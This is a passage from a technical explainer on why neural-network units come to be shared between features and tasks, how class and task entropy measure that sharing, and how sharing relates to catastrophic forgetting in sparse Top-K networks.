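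Only about half of these collisions should leave a polysemantic unit. If the two weights have opposite signs, the ReLU removes the interference and both features can stay on the unit. If they have the same sign, each feature activates the output for the other, and this interference pushes both weights toward zero. One or both soon reach zero, and a feature that loses its weight has to use another unit. The expected number of polysemantic units is therefore about n²/4m, which is 4 for 4,096 units and 64 for 256 units.

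The experiment matched this estimate. The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units, and the number of polysemantic units fell in proportion to 1/m, with a constant close to the predicted 1/4. At the end of training, every weight was either 0 or close to ±1, so the shared units each held two features and did not result from a rotated code.

One reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If two features share a unit with opposite signs and both are present, their activations cancel and the network misses both. The reader expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if each feature occurred independently and often enough. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that an experiment should vary how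 often they do.

Their reply is reasonable for a pair like dogs and abstract algebra, but it leaves open how much co-occurrence it takes to separate two features. In this model, co-occurrence would probably have to separate them early in training. Once the penalty has removed all but one of a feature's weights, a small new weight ε on a spare unit improves the reconstruction of the pair only in proportion to ε², while the penalty for it is λε. The penalty is larger when ε is small enough, so the features can keep sharing a unit even if they sometimes occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) even identifies frequent co-occurrence as a cause of polysemantic latents in sparse autoencoders.

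Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the units, like the L1 penalty, can lock in a collision. A penalty doesn't always increase sharing, though. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), too weak a penalty led to more polysemantic units. A network with no penalty but negative initial biases was about as monosemantic as the best network with a penalty, and did about as well on the task. This supports the idea that a network's initial values affect how many units end up shared.

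In the SDMLP, two features cannot share a unit by having opposite signs on it, because the weights and activations are never negative. They could still share a winner by chance if the other nine winners differed enough to tell them apart, and *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that context could distinguish such features in real networks. But the factor of 1/4 depends on the signs, so there is no reason to expect the same number of shared units in a Top-K layer.

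Training the network again from different random weights can show whether a pairing is due to chance. If a different pair of features shares a unit each time, the pairing depends on the starting weights. The test is less reliable for recognising scarcity. Elhage and colleagues found that patterns of co-occurrence strongly influence which features overlap, so scarcity may produce similar pairs in every run. But it may also allow several equally good pairings, in which case the pairs can still vary by chance.

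### Tasks that need the same step

Sometimes a unit serves two tasks because both require the same computation. The clearest examples come from recurrent networks, in which units also receive the layer's activity from the previous time step, which lets the network remember earlier inputs. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained such networks on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, such as remembering where a stimulus appeared or deciding which of two stimuli was stronger.

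Yang and colleagues measured each unit's involvement in a task by its task variance. They recorded the unit's activity for many stimuli, took the variance across stimuli at each moment and averaged it over time. A unit that alternates between 0 and 2 depending on the stimulus has a variance of 1. A unit that stays at 5 has a variance of 0, because its activity doesn't change with the stimulus and so carries no information about it. To compare tasks A and B, they subtracted the unit's variance in B from its variance in A and divided the result by the sum of the two. This gives 1 for a unit involved only in A, −1 for a unit involved only in B and 0 for a unit equally involved in both.

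Grouping units with similar variances across the 20 tasks revealed clusters that specialised in particular sets of tasks. Silencing a cluster mainly damaged the tasks in which its units had a high variance, which suggests that those tasks relied on the same units for a common purpose. Task variance alone cannot show a common purpose, because a unit can have the same variance in two tasks while tracking the position of a stimulus in one and its strength in the other.

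Driscoll and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for the common purpose in a related set of 15 tasks. As *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes the setup, the network receives a cue for the current task, four noisy sensory signals and a signal to fixate (hold still). In the MemoryPro task, it sees a direction, waits after the stimulus disappears and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction. Both tasks require it to remember an angle during the wait.

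The networks did this with the same pattern of activity, a ring attractor. Each point on the ring is a state in which the whole layer's activity stays constant, and neighbouring points represent neighbouring angles. Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable patterns dynamical motifs, which also include boundaries between two decisions and rotations of the activity. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) shows that the ring for MemoryPro in a later 15-task network depends on the input. Activity settled on a ring-like set of states that preserved the stimulus while the fixation signal was on, and collapsed to a single point when it was off.

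A unit in the ring is active in both memory tasks, but it helps hold an angle in each, so it is shared without necessarily being polysemantic. Ivanov and colleagues similarly distinguish incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions to save space, from structural interference, where the sharing reflects a relation between the features. Their example of structural interference is the days of the week, which a network may place on a common circle because their order matters. Separating such features would discard information about how they are related.

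*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a unit in a language model may also seem to mix two concepts when it responds to a word with two meanings. A unit for the word "bank" would be active in texts about rivers and texts about money, but it would not have been assigned two unrelated features.

Similar activity does not prove that two tasks share a computation. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) constructs two small linear networks that produce exactly the same activity from the same starting point. Only one has a connection from unit y to unit x, so disturbing y affects x only in that network. A stronger test is therefore to disturb the activity during each task and compare the effects. In a 256-unit network trained on the 15 tasks, this method showed that disturbances had comparatively local effects in tasks with an immediate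 response, while the memory tasks had pathways that spanned the delay.

Networks share only some of their activity patterns between tasks, even when they learn all the tasks at once. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice. During the cue that announced the task, activity for four of the tasks lay in largely overlapping sets of directions. Activity for the fifth task, in which the network had to remember options presented one after another, was nearly at right angles to the others. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of similar reuse in the brain. In monkeys that switched between three related tasks, the study found that the same patterns of neural activity carried the relevant information in several of them.

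These recurrent networks lack the competition of a Top-K layer. Any number of their units can be active together, and a motif belongs to the whole population of units rather than to a few winners. They show that joint training can lead to shared steps, but not how often this happens when only ten units may respond. The evidence from competitive networks is more indirect. In the local winner-take-all networks of Srivastava and colleagues, the similar-looking digits 3 and 8 shared more units, as one would expect if those units responded to strokes that both digits contain, whereas chance alone would not favour similar digits.

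### What more units would change

If scarcity is the only cause, sharing becomes unnecessary once there are as many units as features. But before that point, extra units may lead the network to represent more features. In the example with importances 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05, adding a third dimension changes the best capacities from 1, 0.71, 0.29 and 0 to 1, 1, 0.92 and 0.08. The second feature gets its own dimension, but the third now shares one with the fourth, which previously had no capacity. A wider layer can therefore have as much sharing as before, but among less important features. Its loss should still fall because it represents more.

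Sharing by chance declines much more slowly. With 256 features, a layer needs 256 units to give each feature its own, but about 16,000 before the formula n²/4m predicts only one polysemantic unit. In general, the required width grows with the square of the number of features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) similarly assumes at least n² units in its proof that training can recover every feature. That width makes it very likely that each feature starts with a unit that closely matches it and no other feature. For a million features, that would be a trillion units. In a Top-K layer, the added units reduce sharing only if they stay alive.

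A less demanding remedy for sharing by chance might be to intervene in training. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying a shared unit, halving the outgoing weights of both copies to preserve the output, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and resuming training. The researchers hoped each copy would then take over one feature, but they had not tested this. In their own model, nothing would separate the two features unless the noise or some co-occurrence caused sharing to increase the loss.

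Two tasks that need the same step have a reason to share units even when the network has plenty. A wider network would have room for a separate memory ring for each task, but it would have to learn each ring from that task's examples alone, and a single ring already works for both. If sharing persists when there are far more units than n² would require, and the same tasks share units each time the network is retrained, a common computation becomes the more likely explanation.

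## Measuring how consistent a unit is with entropy

To tell whether a wider layer or a different training method reduces sharing, researchers need to measure how many classes or tasks each unit is active for. Bricken and colleagues used the entropy of the classes that activate a unit. A unit with low entropy is consistent, because it is usually active for the same class. They took high entropy as a sign of polysemanticity, but it directly measures only sharing between classes.

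### Calculating a unit's entropy

Once training was over, Bricken and colleagues passed all the CIFAR-10 training images through the network and recorded the winners for each image. For each unit, they counted how many images of each class it won. Dividing these counts by the unit's total gives p(c), the share of its activations that come from class c. The unit's entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

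where the sum runs over the classes and a class with p(c) = 0 adds nothing. Dead units have no activations to count, so Bricken and colleagues left them out.

If all of a unit's activations come from frogs, H is 0. If half come from frogs and half from trucks, H is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (1 bit with base-2 logarithms). If all ten classes contribute equally, H reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.303 nats.

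These values are easier to interpret as exp(H), the effective number of classes, which is 1, 2 and 10 in the three examples. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of biological diversity measures, explains exp(H) as an average rarity. Here, a class's rarity among the unit's activations is 1/p(c), and exp(H) is the geometric mean of these rarities, weighted by p(c). For example, shares of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% give 3.36 effective classes. The effective number is also better for comparisons. When a unit goes from ten equally common classes to five, its effective number halves, but its entropy falls by only 30%.

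### Averaging over a layer

Comparing whole networks requires an average over units. A plain mean gives a unit that wins ten images the same weight as one that wins ten thousand, so Bricken and colleagues weighted each unit's entropy by how often the unit was among the winners. Suppose nine units are each active for 100 images from a single class, and a tenth is active for 9,100 images spread evenly over ten classes. The plain mean is 0.23 nats, which makes the layer look specialised. But 91% of the activations come from the unspecialised unit, and the weighted mean is 2.10 nats.

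The weighted mean is the average uncertainty about a randomly chosen image's class when you know only one of its k winners, also chosen at random. This is because every image has the same number of winners, so the chance of picking a unit equals its share of all activations. With ten equally common classes, 2.303 minus the weighted mean is therefore the information that a randomly chosen winner gives about the class.

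This weighting suits the study of forgetting, because a unit that wins many images also learns from many. But it can hide many rarely active units, so Bricken and colleagues also plotted each unit's entropy against how often it was active. A greedy unit stands out in this plot because both values are high.

### Classes and tasks

Class entropy does not show whether a unit's classes belong to the same task. When every class belongs to exactly one task, the entropy splits into two parts:

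H(class) = H(task) + H(class | task).

The first part is the entropy of the unit's activations over tasks. The second is the entropy over classes within each task, averaged over tasks and weighted by the unit's activity in each.

Suppose cats and dogs belong to one task and frogs to another. A unit equally active for cats and dogs has a class entropy of 0.693, and so does a unit equally active for cats and frogs. The first unit's entropy is all within the task, while the second unit's is all task entropy because that unit is reused across tasks.

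If every task has two classes, the entropy within tasks is at most 0.693 nats, so any class entropy above that must be task entropy. For example, the SDMLP's weighted mean class entropy of 0.99 nats implies an average task entropy of at least 0.30. A unit with class entropy below 0.693 may be used by one task or several. But only five of the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes are tasks, so two classes that share a unit for reasons unrelated to the tasks will belong to different tasks eight times out of nine. Class entropy was therefore a reasonable substitute for task entropy in this experiment. It would be a poor substitute with two tasks of 50 classes each, where a unit used by only one task could reach 3.91 nats.

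Neither entropy gives much weight to a rare second use. A unit active for 100 images of one class and 10 of another has an entropy of 0.305 nats, or 1.36 effective classes, so it looks almost like a specialist. If the classes belong to different tasks, its task entropy is also 0.305 nats. Yet the unit can learn from those ten images every time they come up in training. Bricken and colleagues trained for 300 passes on each task in this analysis, so a unit that won the same ten images throughout would have had 3,000 opportunities to overwrite what it had learned before.

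Different activation patterns can have nearly the same entropy. A unit with 865 activations for frogs and 15 for each of the other nine classes scores 0.692, almost the same as a unit whose activations are split evenly between two classes. Reporting the share of activations that fall outside a unit's main task would distinguish these cases and would also reveal a rare second use.

### Uneven classes

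CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class. In a less balanced dataset, a unit can have low entropy just because one class is common. Suppose there are 900 images of cats and 100 of frogs, and a unit is active for a tenth of each. Its counts are 90 and 10, which give an entropy of 0.325 nats, even though its activity doesn't help predict which animal is in the picture. Dividing each count by the number of images in its class before calculating p(c) corrects this. Both rates are then 10%, and the entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes.

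*Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) uses this correction to find language-model neurons that respond to particular languages. For each language, it estimates the probability that a neuron's activation exceeds zero. It then scales these probabilities to sum to 1 and takes their entropy. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies the method to sparse autoencoder latents as well as neurons.

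Scaling the rates removes the information about how active the unit is. A neuron that is active only for French text has an entropy of 0 whether it is active for 0.1% of that text or 90%. *Language-Specific Neurons* therefore also requires the activation rate to exceed a threshold. It selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, so some neurons would count as language-specific even in a network where every neuron served several languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that neurons shared by several languages can qualify if their entropy is low enough.

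### Units with few activations

Entropy calculated from counts is too low on average, because a small sample tends to miss some of the classes that occasionally activate a unit. A unit with a single activation always has a measured entropy of 0. If a unit is equally likely to be active for any of ten classes, ten activations give an average entropy of 1.77 nats, or about 5.9 effective classes instead of 10.

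The simplest correction, known as Miller–Madow, adds (K − 1)/(2N) to the entropy estimate, where K is the number of classes and N is the number of activations. In this example it adds 0.45 and brings the average to 2.22, close to the true 2.303. But it also adds 0.45 to a true specialist with ten activations, whose entropy should be 0. Strictly, K should count only the classes that can activate the unit, and that number is unknown. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes a common substitute, the number of classes observed. This keeps the specialist's entropy at 0 but corrects the broad unit too little, so its average is only about 2.0.

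This bias makes wide layers look more specialised. With ten winners per image, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images produce 500,000 activations, an average of 500 per unit in a layer of 1,000 units and 50 per unit in a layer of 10,000. If the units respond to all ten classes, the formula gives a bias in the weighted mean of about 0.009 nats for the smaller layer and 0.09 for the larger. A small drop in entropy after widening a layer may therefore come from the smaller samples alone.

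Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) showed in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* that the choice of estimator can change a result substantially. When they repeated a study of the association between the grammatical gender of nouns and the adjectives that describe them, a better estimator nearly halved the measured association, although it remained statistically significant in five of seven languages. For very small samples, they recommend the Chao–Shen estimator, which uses the number of outcomes seen only once to estimate how much is missing from the sample.

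Entropy corrections fail when there are too few observations. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) groups inputs by the full pattern of active and inactive units. When almost every pattern occurs only once, each group contains a single class, so the patterns appear to identify the class perfectly even if the network has learned nothing about it. Standard corrections, including Miller–Madow, did not fix these estimates. A unit that activates only once or twice has the same problem, so it is safer to report such units separately than to call them specialists.

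### What counts as active

Networks without Top-K need a threshold for activity, and the choice of threshold can change whether a unit looks consistent. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined a unit in the image network AlexNet that seemed to detect monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, for an entropy of only 0.08 nats. But when they lowered the threshold to the level that best balanced finding monarchs against excluding other images, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else.

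Part of that contrast comes from class sizes. Only 1,241 of the 721,536 images showed monarchs, so even if the unit activated on a small share of images from the other 999 classes, those images would far outnumber the monarchs. The high threshold is also misleading, because it excludes 95% of the monarchs. The unit responds more to monarchs than to most classes, but neither threshold alone describes it well.

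*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) found that the threshold mattered less. It counted a ReLU unit as active whenever its output was above zero, and dividing the outputs into more than two levels did not significantly change the results. Its "entropy" is a different quantity that measures how much the unit's own output varies, so a unit that is on for half of all images has the maximum value even if those images all come from a few classes. The networks classified small images into ten classes, so the result may not carry over to AlexNet, which has a thousand.

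The activation threshold also determines which units are included in an average. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) used a threshold based on mean activation. With this threshold, often only some of the latents in Top-K autoencoders had any active inputs. *TopK Language Models* (2025) used a much higher threshold for its measures of entropy over words and meanings, 70% of the 99.9th percentile of average activations. Averages computed with these two thresholds would cover different units.

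Even with Top-K, counting treats a barely winning unit the same as a strongly active one. Suppose a unit wins 50 frog images with an activation of 1 and 50 truck images with an activation of 0.1. Counting wins gives an entropy of 0.693 nats. Summing the activations gives totals of 50 and 5, and an entropy of 0.305 nats. The second entropy is probably more relevant to forgetting in the SDMLP, where changes to a winner's output weights are proportional to its activation.

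### The choice of labels

A unit's entropy also depends on which labels the researcher uses. A unit equally active for the six animal classes in CIFAR-10 and inactive for the others has a class entropy of 1.79 nats, but if the labels are only "animal" and "vehicle", its entropy is 0. Merging labels can lower entropy but never raise it. The maximum entropy also depends on the number of labels, so 0.693 nats indicates a fairly selective unit with ten labels but a completely unselective one with two. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, similarly note that their own measure of selectivity tends to be higher when the set of concepts is smaller. Because of this ambiguity, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* compares whole populations of units instead of trying to determine whether any one unit is monosemantic.

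A unit that responds to a single broad feature has high entropy if the feature has no label of its own. If the fur unit described earlier is equally active for cats, dogs and horses, its entropy is 1.10 nats, the same as for a unit equally active for frogs, ships and trucks. *Entropy and Diversity* raises the same objection in ecology, where a forest of ten equally common larch species scores as high as a forest of ten equally common but very different tree species.

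Its remedy is to account for how similar species are. For a unit, this means replacing p(c) inside the logarithm with the average similarity between class c and the classes of all the unit's activations. If cats, dogs and horses each have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and 1 to themselves, that average is 0.87, and the fur unit has 1.15 effective classes instead of 3. However, somebody must decide how similar the classes are, and an overall similarity between cats and horses may have little to do with what the unit detects.

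The uncorrected score exaggerates how hard the fur unit is to interpret. But if the score is meant to measure sharing between tasks, and cats and horses belong to different tasks, then a high task entropy is correct because the unit is exposed to both. Low entropy can also make a unit look easier to interpret than it is. The truck unit has a class entropy of 0 even though it responds to both wheels and lettering.

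### Comparing units with chance

Shuffling the labels shows how selective a unit would look by chance. The unit is still active for the same images, but their labels are random, so any remaining selectivity comes from the small sample. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* describes such a procedure for brain cells, with 100 shuffles per cell. The average information in the shuffled data estimates the bias, and a cell counts as informative only if its real value exceeds the highest shuffled value.

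Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, found that this kind of comparison is necessary when neurons are rarely active. They recorded neurons in the hippocampus of mice running along a track and measured how much each neuron's activity revealed about the mouse's position. If all K positions are equally common, their measure equals ln K − H (converted to bits), so underestimating the entropy H means overestimating the information. The neurons were active less than 1% of the time, and the less active ones appeared more informative. One neuron with no significant preference for any position scored higher than another neuron that did have a significant preference.

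Sheintuch and colleagues found that subtracting the shuffled information removes too much from selective neurons, because shuffling spreads a neuron's activity over more positions, which increases the bias. They instead subtracted a fraction of the shuffled value, which they set by comparing how the real and shuffled values changed with the amount of data. Suppose a unit's information falls from 1.3 to 1.2 nats when the sample doubles, while the shuffled value falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The real value fell half as much, so we estimate its remaining bias as half of 0.2, which gives a corrected value of 1.1. Plain subtraction would give 1.0. In simulations, the scaled correction reached 90% of the true information with less than six minutes of data, while plain subtraction reached 86% with twenty minutes.

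Searching many units for the most selective one can also produce false positives. Knauer and Rodner searched TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, for neurons that responded to single diagnosis codes in hospital records. They picked the best combination of neuron and code for each of four prediction tasks. After they corrected for the number of combinations searched, only two of the four chosen combinations were statistically significant.

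### A short recipe

For each unit, we count how many inputs from each class activate it. We divide each count by the number of inputs in that class, then scale the results to add up to 1. The entropy of these proportions is the unit's class entropy. Adding together the proportions for classes in the same task and taking the entropy again gives its task entropy. Both entropies should be reported with the number of activations used to calculate them.

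The next step is to shuffle the labels among the inputs 100 times and recalculate the class entropy each time. A unit counts as more selective than chance if its class entropy is lower with the real labels than in every shuffle. An unselective unit has about a 1 in 101 chance of passing this test, so in a layer of 1,000 such units, about ten would appear selective.

To test whether the division into tasks affected sharing, one can keep the class counts and regroup the classes into different tasks. Ten classes can be paired in 945 ways. If the average task entropy is lower for the real pairing than for nearly all the others, units tend to respond to classes that the network learned together. Shuffling labels among inputs cannot show this, because it breaks up the classes as well as the tasks.

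## The experiment linking unit entropy to forgetting

Bricken and colleagues calculated unit entropy to find out why the SDMLP forgets less than similar networks. They compared it with four networks that lack some or all of its modifications. In general, networks whose units served more classes remembered less.

All five networks had one layer of 1,000 units, and the Top-K networks had 10 winners per image. Each network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then learned the five two-class tasks of CIFAR-10 one after another, with 300 passes through the data for each task. Bricken and colleagues then measured the weighted mean class entropy of each finished network on all the CIFAR-10 training images.

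| Network | Mean class entropy | Effective classes | Possible mean task entropy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDMLP | 0.99 | 2.7 | 0.30–0.99 | 0.54 |
| SDMLP with masking | 1.36 | 3.9 | 0.67–1.36 | 0.35 |
| Plain Top-K | 1.48 | 4.4 | 0.79–1.48 | 0.29 |
| SDMLP without unit-length weights | 1.96 | 7.1 | 1.27–1.61 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 2.25 | 9.5 | 1.56–1.61 | 0.21 |

Bricken and colleagues do not say whether they measured entropy in nats or bits, but the values fit nats. Almost every unit in the ReLU network is active for almost every image, so its entropy should be close to the maximum, which is 2.303 nats or 3.32 bits. The measured value is 2.25.

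The effective classes and the ranges for task entropy follow from the class entropies. Sharing within tasks can add at most 0.693 nats to class entropy, and with five tasks, task entropy cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The ReLU network is close to this limit, so its units serve all five tasks almost equally. The ranges for the SDMLP and its masked version overlap, so their class entropies don't prove that the SDMLP shares its units less between tasks. Calculating task entropy from the same counts would show whether it does.

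The ReLU network's entropy is high partly because the count ignores how strongly a unit responds. The value of 2.25 shows that nearly every unit can learn from every class, but not that it responds equally strongly to each.

### Greedy units, dead units and image-like weights

Without the limit on weight length, 13 greedy units with very large weights dominated much of the SDMLP. Some were active for up to half of all images. Each of the ten classes supplies a tenth of the images, so a unit active for half the images must respond to at least five classes and have a high entropy, at least 1.61 nats. If all 13 units were that active, they would fill 6.5 of the 10 winning places on average and account for 65% of the weighted mean.

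Plain Top-K had a different problem, in that 55% of its units were dead, compared with 18% in the SDMLP without unit-length weights. This left about 450 units to cover all the data, so the average living unit won 2.2% of the images instead of the 1% it would have won if no units were dead. The entropy calculation leaves out dead units, so it reflects this loss of capacity only through its effect on the remaining units.

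With masking, the units that served the most classes were also the most active. Masking left more units inactive during each task, so fewer were available to learn it. In the full SDMLP, by contrast, the units fell into two groups by how often they had been active during training. Bricken and colleagues believe this pattern comes from subnetworks that are active only for particular tasks, though a unit's total activity count doesn't show which tasks activated it.

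They also displayed the weights of a few randomly chosen SDMLP units as pictures. These showed a bird, a frog and several deer and horses, while the weights of ReLU units showed nothing recognisable. The three images that most strongly activated the frog unit were all of frogs.

These pictures come from different networks, which learned directly from CIFAR-10 pixels. The networks in the entropy comparison did not receive pixels, so their weights don't form pictures. The code that Bricken and colleagues released includes a separate program for producing the picture-like weights, with 10,000 units instead of 1,000.

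Even in the pixel networks, a recognisable picture doesn't guarantee low entropy. An SDMLP unit's weights come to resemble a blend of the images it wins. If most of those images show frogs, the blend can look like a frog even though the unit also wins some trucks.

### What else differed between the networks

Accuracy falls as entropy rises across the five networks, except that the last two are out of order. If entropy and accuracy were unrelated, a random ordering of five networks would fit an inverse relationship at least this well about 1 time in 24. But two of the networks retained only the final task, with an accuracy of about 0.20 that could hardly fall further. Most of the evidence about how retention varies with entropy therefore comes from the other three.

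Bell and Lawrence (2021), in *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, warn that experiments without intervention can establish association but not cause. Bricken and colleagues intervened by changing the network's design, which shows that the design affects forgetting. However, they did not change entropy while holding everything else fixed, so the design may affect forgetting through something other than entropy.

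The closest comparison is between the SDMLP and its masked version, which differ only in how they turn scores into activations. However, the SDMLP's subtraction also makes the winners learn more slowly, which could reduce forgetting without changing specialisation. Plain Top-K differs in more ways, including its many dead units. Having fewer working units could raise both entropy and forgetting. An SDMLP with only 450 units would help test this, because it would have about as many working units as the plain Top-K network but keep the other modifications.

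Sparse activity alone isn't enough to prevent forgetting, since plain Top-K activates ten units per image, just like the SDMLP. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and recommends activation functions whose gradients are sparse too. But the losing units in a Top-K layer already receive no gradient, so dead units and unlimited weights seem to better explain plain Top-K's poor retention.

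The entropy experiment used gradient descent with momentum, which lowers the SDMLP's accuracy. In the main comparison of SDMLP variants, which trained for 2,000 passes on each task, the standard version without momentum reached an accuracy of 0.63. Adding momentum lowered this to 0.54, and using Adam or RMSProp lowered it to 0.23 and 0.20 respectively. Masking gave 0.38, skipping the gradual reduction of k gave 0.35, and allowing negative weights gave 0.57. Removing the limit on weight length, adding a bias to the hidden units, and adding a bias to the output layer each gave 0.20.

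Calculating entropy for all these variants would be a much better test than using five networks. The output bias is especially interesting because it acts after the units have competed, so the hidden units may remain specialised. If they do, entropy would be low even though accuracy is very poor.

A network with high-entropy units may also remember well. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. It reached 0.67 with 1,000 units and no Top-K competition, slightly above the SDMLP's 0.63. The entropy analysis did not include this network, but nothing in EWC requires units to specialise. If its units do have high entropy, a network can share units widely and still remember well as long as it protects the right weights. Combining EWC with the SDMLP gave 0.83, which suggests that the two methods help in partly different ways.

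The number of winners also affects forgetting. With one winner per image, the SDMLP reached 0.70 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.63 with ten winners. The difference was larger on handwritten digits (0.69 against 0.53) and on pictures of clothing (0.73 against 0.53). With fewer winners, each image changes fewer units, so forgetting could fall even if the units served as many classes as before.

Results with an older measure of sharing are a further reason for caution. In 1991, Robert French argued that networks forget because different inputs produce overlapping activity patterns. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, measured this overlap by multiplying each unit's activations for two inputs and averaging over the units. They trained small networks with four optimisers and found that the optimisers ranked differently by overlap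 than by retention, the accuracy left on an earlier task. They therefore advise against using overlap as the only measure of forgetting.

Their results also show that even direct measures of forgetting can rank optimisers differently. On handwritten digits, networks trained with RMSProp retained the first task best, but those trained with plain gradient descent relearned it fastest. RMSProp was among the worst choices for the SDMLP, so an optimiser's effect depends on the network and the test.

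### Forgetting can change entropy

The entropies in the experiment come from finished networks, after any forgetting has happened. Suppose a unit is active only for frogs after the first task. If training on trucks then moves its weights partway towards trucks, it may end up equally active for both, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. In this case, the same weight change damaged the unit's response to frogs and caused it to be shared.

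If the weights move further, the unit may respond only to trucks. Its entropy then returns to 0, even though it has completely lost its earlier role. A network could therefore forget a great deal and still finish with specialised units. The networks that forgot most did not finish with only specialised units, but this possibility makes final entropy an unreliable record of a unit's role across tasks over time.

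Some evidence suggests that the networks differed before they began to forget. After the initial training on ImageNet, Bricken and colleagues plotted the units' weights and the CIFAR-10 images on a two-dimensional map. Only the SDMLP's units were spread across the images in a meaningful pattern. This supports the idea that its initial training prepared separate groups of units for different kinds of image. But the map doesn't show how many classes activate each unit, and two dimensions can't preserve all the distances between the points.

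A simple check would be whether class entropy just before the first CIFAR-10 task predicts later forgetting. One could then recalculate entropy after each task, using images from all ten classes. Bricken and colleagues had the networks needed for this, since they saved each one every 100 passes, or three times per task. If entropy rises only after accuracy on an old task has fallen, the rise can't have caused that fall.

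A stronger test would be to train the network on a second task, reset the highest-entropy units to the weights they had after the first task, and measure how much accuracy on the first task recovers. For comparison, one could reset the same number of low-entropy units, matched to the high-entropy units for how often they are active and how far their weights have moved. If resetting the high-entropy units recovers much more accuracy, most of the damage probably occurred in them. This result would not establish whether the damage occurred because those units were shared between tasks.

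### Changing how much units share

To test the effect of sharing itself, researchers need to change it during training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, show one way of doing this. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

(a − b)/(a + b),

where a is its average activation for the class that activates it most, and b is its average activation for the other classes. They also added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 has a selectivity of 0.8. Subtracting a multiple α of the average selectivity from the loss makes units more selective when α is positive and less selective when it is negative.

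In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Reducing selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, and increasing it lowered accuracy significantly. Specialised units are therefore not necessary for good classification when a network learns all the classes together. But the experiment doesn't test forgetting, because the networks never switched tasks.

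This method would be harder to apply to continual learning. Each task includes only two classes, so the extra term can't measure whether a unit also responds to classes from earlier tasks. One solution is to keep some old images and use them only to calculate selectivity. Another is to change selectivity during the initial training and then train all the networks on the tasks in the same way. In both cases, the networks would need similar numbers of living units and similar learning speeds for the comparison to isolate the effect of sharing.

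Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, directly controlled sharing between features and tasks rather than in individual units. Their toy network represented 80 known features in 20 dimensions and learned five tasks in sequence. They varied how many features the tasks had in common and whether those features kept the same relation to the correct answer. They measured forgetting as the average fraction of earlier performance the network lost.

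When the tasks shared no features, forgetting was close to zero. In this model, a feature that is absent from the new task receives no gradient, so its representation stays the same. When the tasks shared all their features, forgetting was 0.21 if the features kept their old meaning, 0.33 if their meaning reversed and 0.36 if they no longer helped predict the answer. This is good evidence that sharing features can cause forgetting, but the amount depends heavily on what those features mean in the new task.

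Most of the loss in the 0.21 case was recoverable. The new task had strengthened the shared features, so the old readout no longer matched their size, but a newly trained readout could still recover nearly all the information. Unit entropy doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the new task reverses a feature's meaning, because a unit active equally often in both tasks would have the same task entropy either way.

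Masip and colleagues also trained a Vision Transformer, a larger image network, on the same kind of five-task split of CIFAR-10. When the network was given the task each image came from, its important features mainly faded and their overlap stayed fairly stable. When it had to choose among all ten classes, as in the SDMLP experiment, overlap appeared to play a larger role. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

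Reusing part of a network can even protect what it has learned. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compare networks that produce the same output but compute it in different ways. In one experiment, some networks represent y = |x| with a single mechanism for both sides of zero, while others learn it by ordinary training and treat the two sides separately. Lehman and Stanley then train each network only on positive values of x, repeatedly changing the function's slope and returning it to its original value.

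The networks with a single mechanism preserved the untrained negative side much better. Changing one weight changed both slopes, and changing it back restored both. But this works only when the new examples fit the shared mechanism, and even then a large jump in slope could break it. A unit that serves two tasks because both need the same step might behave similarly, provided the new task changes that step in a way that also suits the old one.

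### Overlap and the strength of features

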